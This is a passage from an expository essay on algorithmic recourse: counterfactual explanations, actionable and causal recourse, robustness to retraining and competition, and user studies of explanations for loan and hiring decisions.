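The refused applicant has income 1 and savings 2, her score is the smaller of the two, and she needs a score of 2. Suppose both features have a MAD of 1. Extra savings would add distance without raising her score, so the search changes only her income. Raising it by $\delta$ makes the objective $\lambda(1-\delta)^2 + \delta$, which is lowest at $\delta = 1 - 1/(2\lambda)$. The search gives an income of 1.5 when $\lambda$ is 1, 1.9 when it is 5 and 1.99 when it is 50. The result approaches 2 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it, so the lender has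 to round up, or it will refuse an applicant who follows the advice exactly. After rounding, the advice is to raise her income from 1 to 2, which gives her a feature, a direction and an amount, as none of her attributions did.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a related definition, in which an explanation is a set of inputs that changes the decision when all of them change, but not when only some do. This definition doesn't involve distance. At a threshold of 2, income alone is such a set, while at 2.5 the set is income and savings together. She can learn from this, but not from importance weights, whether she needs to change one thing or both.

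The nearest input with the desired decision may not be something a person could become. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a network that predicts law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Some of the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, while those for white students did not. This is useful evidence that race affects the network's predictions, but it gives the students nothing they can act on. Wachter and colleagues also point out that the same kind of search produces adversarial perturbations, tiny alterations to a picture that make a network misclassify it. The altered picture is very close to the original but doesn't look like anything a camera would produce.

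### Restricting the search to feasible actions

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search for actions instead of inputs:

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that the model approves } x + a \text{ and } a \in A(x)$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of actions this person could take. It can exclude changes to age, decreases in education, and a fractional number of credit cards. If the refused applicant can raise her income by up to 2, and smaller changes are preferred, the best action is to raise it by 1. If she can raise it by no more than 0.5, no action will work.

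Ustun and colleagues' software can prove that no action works, which the earlier search can't do. That search may miss workable actions, so when it finds nothing or suggests a change of race, the person may still have a better option. The proof is possible because the software handles only linear models, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. It gives each feature a grid of possible values and passes the problem to a standard solver, which takes under 0.1 seconds to find the easiest action or prove that there is none. For other models, Ustun and colleagues suggest using a linear approximation near the case, as LIME does, but the software could then no longer prove that no action works.

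After finding the easiest way to change one combination of features, the software can also exclude that combination and search again. This gives the applicant a list of alternatives, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. One person refused by a credit card model could get approved by paying $790 instead of nothing on the latest bill, or by having a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one. Paying $515 and having a zero balance in two of the months would also work.

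Searching for feasible actions can show a lender that its model leaves some applicants no way to get approved. Ustun and colleagues trained several logistic regressions on data from 30,000 credit card customers, varying the strength of a penalty that discouraged using many features. The models had similar error rates. Those with a weak penalty left everyone some way to get approved, but those with a strong penalty dropped features that people could change, which left some applicants with none. Among people who had a way, the median person had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles under the weakest penalty and 39 under the strongest. The researchers traced the cases where people had no way to get approved to a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, and suggested recording only recent defaults.

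In another test, they removed everyone under 35 from a model's training data. The median young adult then had to move some feature by 66 percentiles to get approved, compared with 14 when the training data included young people. Both models approved the same share of applicants. Better advice wouldn't have helped these young adults much, because every option open to them under the model trained without young people was hard.

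### When one change leads to another

The applicant in the earlier scorecard example could lose the loan by following accurate advice to earn more, because moving to a better-paid job would reset her length of employment. When advice doesn't mention every feature, Ustun and colleagues suggest that the lender either list what must stay the same or ask for more than the minimum as a buffer. The list seems better here, because a buffer large enough to cover a change of job would mean telling her to earn $65,000 instead of $50,000, far more than she needs if she stays in her current job.

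A more ambitious remedy uses a causal model, which describes how changing one feature affects the others. Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, demonstrate this with simulated data in which the second of two variables is 0.3 times the first plus an amount specific to each person. The decision model approves anyone whose first variable plus five times the second is at least $225,000. If the variables were salary and savings, for example, a person might have a salary of $70,000 and savings of $26,000.

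| Advice | Salary | Savings | Salary + 5 × savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70,000 | $26,000 | $200,000 |
| Raise salary, assuming savings stay fixed | $95,000 | $26,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise savings only | $70,000 | $31,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise salary and let savings follow | $80,000 | $29,000 | $225,000 |

The software calculates the last row in three steps. It first works out the part of her savings that doesn't depend on her salary, which is $26,000 − 0.3 × $70,000 = $5,000. It then sets her salary to the new value, and finally recomputes her savings as 0.3 × $80,000 + $5,000 = $29,000. A raise of $10,000 is enough because it also increases her savings by $3,000, while advice that ignores this link would put the required raise at $25,000. Karimi and colleagues found that actions chosen this way required smaller changes than those based on the nearest counterfactual. But they chose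 the structure of the simulated data themselves, so this part of their evidence shows how much a correct causal model would help, not how easily a lender could get one.

Advice tailored to the individual is hard to produce. According to König and colleagues, it requires the full equations for how the variables affect one another. With only a diagram of which variables affect which, the advice has to rely on average effects for similar people, which are less accurate. Beretta (2026) notes in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that stronger causal conclusions need stronger assumptions, many of which nobody can test directly.

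A causal model must also include the right variables. A model with only income and length of employment couldn't help the scorecard applicant, because a raise and a new job can both take her income to $53,000, but only the new job resets her length of employment. The model would also need to represent how she raises her income.

The effects of a change can also take time to appear. The person in the table may need years to save the extra $3,000. If she reapplies the month after her raise, her total will be $80,000 + 5 × $26,000 = $210,000, and the lender will refuse her again. Beretta proposes counting the time an action's effects take to spread through the causal diagram as part of that action's difficulty, and warns that ignoring this time could worsen inequalities for disadvantaged groups. Simple counterfactual advice is safer here because it assumes that nothing else will improve by itself.

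### Whose effort counts?

Any search for the easiest action needs a measure of difficulty, called a cost function. Ustun and colleagues base theirs on how far a person would move relative to other people. One of their functions treats a rise as harder near the top than in the middle, so going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as between six and seven times as hard as going from the 50th to the 55th. This seems more sensible than counting dollars, but by default it treats a move between the same two percentiles as equally hard for every feature and every person.

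Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, estimate the difficulty of each feature by asking people which of two features is harder to change. If $\beta_i$ is the cost of feature $i$, the chance that someone judges it harder to change than feature $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

If 80% of people say that raising income is harder than closing a bank account, for example, the difficulty score for raising income is higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. Comparisons are easier to make than exact estimates, but the method still uses the same scores for everyone. An applicant whose employer has just offered her more hours would get the same advice as one on a fixed pension.

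The alternative is to let people set their own limits. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a website where a refused applicant can mark each feature as easy, hard or impossible to change, choose an acceptable range, and limit how many features a plan may alter. The software then generates new plans that fit those choices. It works for models that add up a separate curve for each feature plus some effects of pairs of features, and this structure makes it fast enough to use interactively.

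The 41 participants were crowdworkers who played the role of refused loan applicants, using data from a real American lending company. They disagreed sharply about which changes would be easy. Six of the plans they chose came from settings that marked the loan amount as very easy to change, and nine came from settings that marked it as impossible to change. A developer who ruled out changes to the loan amount for everyone would therefore remove a good option for some people, while one who allowed them would give others a plan they couldn't use. One participant liked a plan because lower credit utilisation would be good for them anyway, a benefit that a cost function would not usually take into account.

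The study is weaker evidence that the tool helps people find better plans. Of the 41 participants, 33 chose plans based on their own settings, and 8 chose one of the default plans. But the typical participant saw about 15 plans, the last 10 of which were based on their settings, so about 27 people would have chosen one of those plans if they had picked at random. The study also had no comparison group, and nobody had to carry out the plan they chose. Seven participants reported strange suggestions, such as getting a loan by asking for $13 more.

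Beretta's own tool, Feature Space Navigator, has no built-in limits. People change the features directly and see what happens to the decision, relying on their own knowledge of what is possible. He illustrates it with examples from standard datasets. Participants in the GAM Coach study seemed to like this kind of exploration, since 32 of the 41 tried hypothetical values even though the task didn't require it. More than half of the features they explored weren't in any plan on their screen. A lender that wants to keep its model secret may be reluctant to allow such exploration.

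### When advice changes the prediction but not the outcome

Lenders want borrowers who repay, but an applicant gets the loan by changing the model's prediction. An applicant can do that without becoming more likely to repay, because a model can use features that predict repayment but don't cause it. For a 28-year-old denied a loan by one model, the changes listed by Ustun and colleagues' software included raising credit utilisation from 35.89% to 36.63% and having a payment 60 to 89 days late, neither of which would plausibly make someone a safer borrower.

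König and colleagues use the example of a company that selects programmers for interview. Past candidates who did well often had a master's degree in software engineering or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Getting the degree makes a person a better programmer. Activity on GitHub is a result of being one, and there are tools that generate it automatically. The researchers compare three ways to choose advice:

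- A counterfactual explanation finds the nearest input that the model would accept.
- Causal recourse finds the cheapest action that will probably lead the model to accept the person, taking into account its effects on other features.
- Improvement-focused recourse finds the cheapest action that will probably make the person qualified.

The first two can recommend buying fake activity if it costs less than a degree. Improvement-focused recourse recommends only actions that affect the causes of being qualified. An accurate model will then usually accept the person as well.

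But applicants won't necessarily prefer the honest advice. The degree might take two years and the fake activity an afternoon, so if the model counts both, someone who reapplies next week to an unchanged model may do better with the fake activity. The company has the opposite interest. König and colleagues cite research finding that offering recourse typically makes the best possible model less accurate, so companies have some reason not to offer it. Advice that improves the outcome could serve both sides, but giving it requires knowing what causes the outcome, and no one can learn that from the company's model, however faithful its attributions are.

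### Will the advice still work when she comes back?

A model may change before an applicant finishes following advice based on it. König and colleagues cite studies showing that advice can stop working when a model is retrained on data from another period or place, or even on the same data, because training runs naturally vary. Researchers have responded with methods that look for changes that would satisfy a range of possible models.

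This robustness takes more effort. The refused applicant can meet the current threshold by raising her income by 1, to 2. To be safe against a rise in the threshold to 2.5, she would need to raise her income by 1.5 and her savings by 0.5, a total change of 2. If the threshold then stays the same, she will have made twice the change she needed to get the loan.

König and colleagues study how the advice itself can cause the change. Suppose the company in their example interviews people if at least 60% of past candidates with similar profiles were qualified. Of 100 candidates with an active GitHub profile, 80 were qualified, so an active profile is enough to get an interview. The company then tells 100 refused candidates, of whom 10 are qualified, to become more active, and they all install a tool that generates the activity for them. Now only 90 of the 200 candidates with active profiles, or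 45%, are qualified. When the company retrains its model, an active profile is no longer enough, so the company refuses both the people who followed its advice and the 80 qualified candidates who were already active. If the 100 people had taken a course that made 80 of them qualified, the share would have stayed at 80% and the advice would have kept working.

König and colleagues prove that advice keeps working after retraining if people with the same new features are equally likely to be qualified regardless of which advice, if any, they followed. Fake activity fails this condition because 80% of candidates who were always active are qualified, compared with 10% of those who became active on the company's advice. In their experiments, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often stopped working after retraining, while improvement-focused recourse kept working across a wide range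 of simulated settings.

These results apply when many people follow the advice and the company then fits the best possible model with the same cut-off. One applicant acting alone won't shift a model trained on thousands of people. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models the advice and the retraining together, and gives algorithms that are guaranteed to converge under its assumptions.

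*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) shows that even advice that really improves applicants can fail if places are limited. Suppose ten people apply for three loans, and the top three have scores of 9, 8 and 7. The lender tells three refused applicants to reach 7, and all of them do. Four people now have a score of 7 and only one loan is left for them, so each has a 25% chance. On average, fewer than one of the three who followed the advice gets a loan, although the scoring model hasn't changed.

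Jabbari's remedy is to anticipate the new threshold. The lender chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for, so as to minimise

$$C - \lambda V$$

where $C$ is the average cost to refused applicants, including those who try and fail, $V$ is the share of refused applicants who later succeed, and $\lambda$ sets how much success is worth. In the example, the lender could advise one person to aim for 7.5. That person would certainly get a loan, and the other two would be spared a wasted effort. In experiments on four real and two synthetic datasets, anticipating the threshold made advice succeed significantly more often than aiming for the original threshold. Setting a different target for each person achieved the highest success rates but cost more, while a common target was often better value at low and medium success rates.

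However, advice cannot create more places. If the lender can accept a share $\alpha$ of all applicants, at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ of those it first refused can succeed later, even if they displace everyone it first accepted. That is 3 out of 7 in the example, and 11% if the lender accepts one applicant in ten. The remedy also means deliberately withholding advice from some people, including some who could have reached the original threshold. A university with a fixed number of places clearly faces this problem, but a lender that can borrow more money to fund more good loans may not.

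A lender could instead promise to accept anyone who makes the stated change. GAM Coach lets people save a verifiable receipt of their plan, which could record such a promise. The promise would protect applicants if the lender retrained its model, but it would be expensive if people could easily follow the advice without becoming safer borrowers. A lender with only three loans to give also couldn't keep its promise to four people with receipts who had all made the change.

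### What did people learn from counterfactuals?

Researchers have designed many more methods for generating counterfactuals than they have tested on people. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review that found only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users. In their own experiment, 127 participants tried to predict whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: the number of drinks, the person's weight and sex, how long they had been drinking, and whether their stomach was full.

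Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the right answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that 3 units instead of 5 would have kept John under the limit. Another group saw what the study calls a causal explanation, such as "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units". The third group saw only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. The table shows accuracy over both parts and the total of each person's ratings for satisfaction and trust.

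| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points compared with no explanation, or about four more correct answers out of 80. The published averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% interval of 1 to 8 points. The advantage over causal explanations was 2.2 points, with an interval of about −1 to 6, so there may be no real advantage or a moderately useful one.

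People's opinions of the explanations differed much more than their accuracy. They were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations and trusted them more, although they had not learned measurably more from them. Ratings alone would therefore have made counterfactuals seem far better. But counterfactuals weren't rated significantly higher than no explanation, so much of the gap came from how little people liked the causal explanations. These may have annoyed people by repeating a fact already on the screen.

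Each "causal" explanation in this study names a single feature and its value, much like an item in a refusal letter, and is unrelated to the causal models described earlier. The experiment therefore gives a little evidence about how advice compares with stated reasons, but none about how it compares with attributions, since participants didn't see a number for each feature. It also tested whether people could predict the app's decisions about strangers, not whether they could work out how to change a decision about themselves. Warren and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people were worse at producing a change that would alter a system's output than at predicting the output. A counterfactual gives an applicant such a change, which she would have to work out herself if she had only a list of reasons.

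Participants also did better when a feature had few possible values. Whichever explanation they saw, their accuracy for sex and stomach fullness improved between the two parts of the experiment, but their accuracy for drinks, weight and drinking time did not. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to follow advice to turn a credit score from bad to good than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6. But the simpler advice would leave out the amount of change needed, and including that amount is one of the main advantages of a counterfactual over an attribution.

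### Would advice beat a list of attributions?

There is a good case that advice on what to change serves affected people better, but it rests on what the explanations contain. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compare the outputs of counterfactual methods and SHAP in three case studies based on business data, but they don't compare people who used the two methods. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) give the example of a job applicant in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*. He learns from a counterfactual that he would have got an interview if his CV had included the programming language Python. A SHAP chart of the same decision ranks Python below several other features, and changing those might not get him an interview. Greene and colleagues argue that the chart could confuse him about what to do, which is plausible, but they don't test it.

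Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple study. They could describe a refusal to several groups of people, give one group an attribution list and another a counterfactual, and ask everyone what they would do next. They could then run each answer through the model to count how many would lead to approval, and estimate how much effort each would take. These results would be closer to what applicants need than measures of satisfaction or of the ability to predict decisions about other people.

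The GAM Coach study and the alcohol experiment don't show what happens after a real refusal, because their participants had no loan at stake and neither study followed anyone through months of paying off debt and applying again. Opportunities to observe real applicants may be scarce, since Greene and colleagues wrote in 2023 that consumer-facing uses of explanation methods were still rare. A convincing field trial would randomly assign refused applicants to get the usual letter, a letter with attributions, or a letter with a tested plan. It would record what they changed, what it cost them and whether they got credit. It would also need to check whether they repaid, because someone who gets a loan she can't afford has not benefited from the advice.

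Whether such advice serves people better may also depend on who pays for the explanations. Greene and colleagues suggest that companies could fund them by selling advertising space next to each one, and warn of "spam explanations", which include unnecessary features to attract more advertisers. A lender paid this way could tell the applicant with income 1 and savings 2 to raise both, and show her an advertisement for a savings account beside that advice. She would be approved if she raised both, but the extra savings would have made no difference to the decision.
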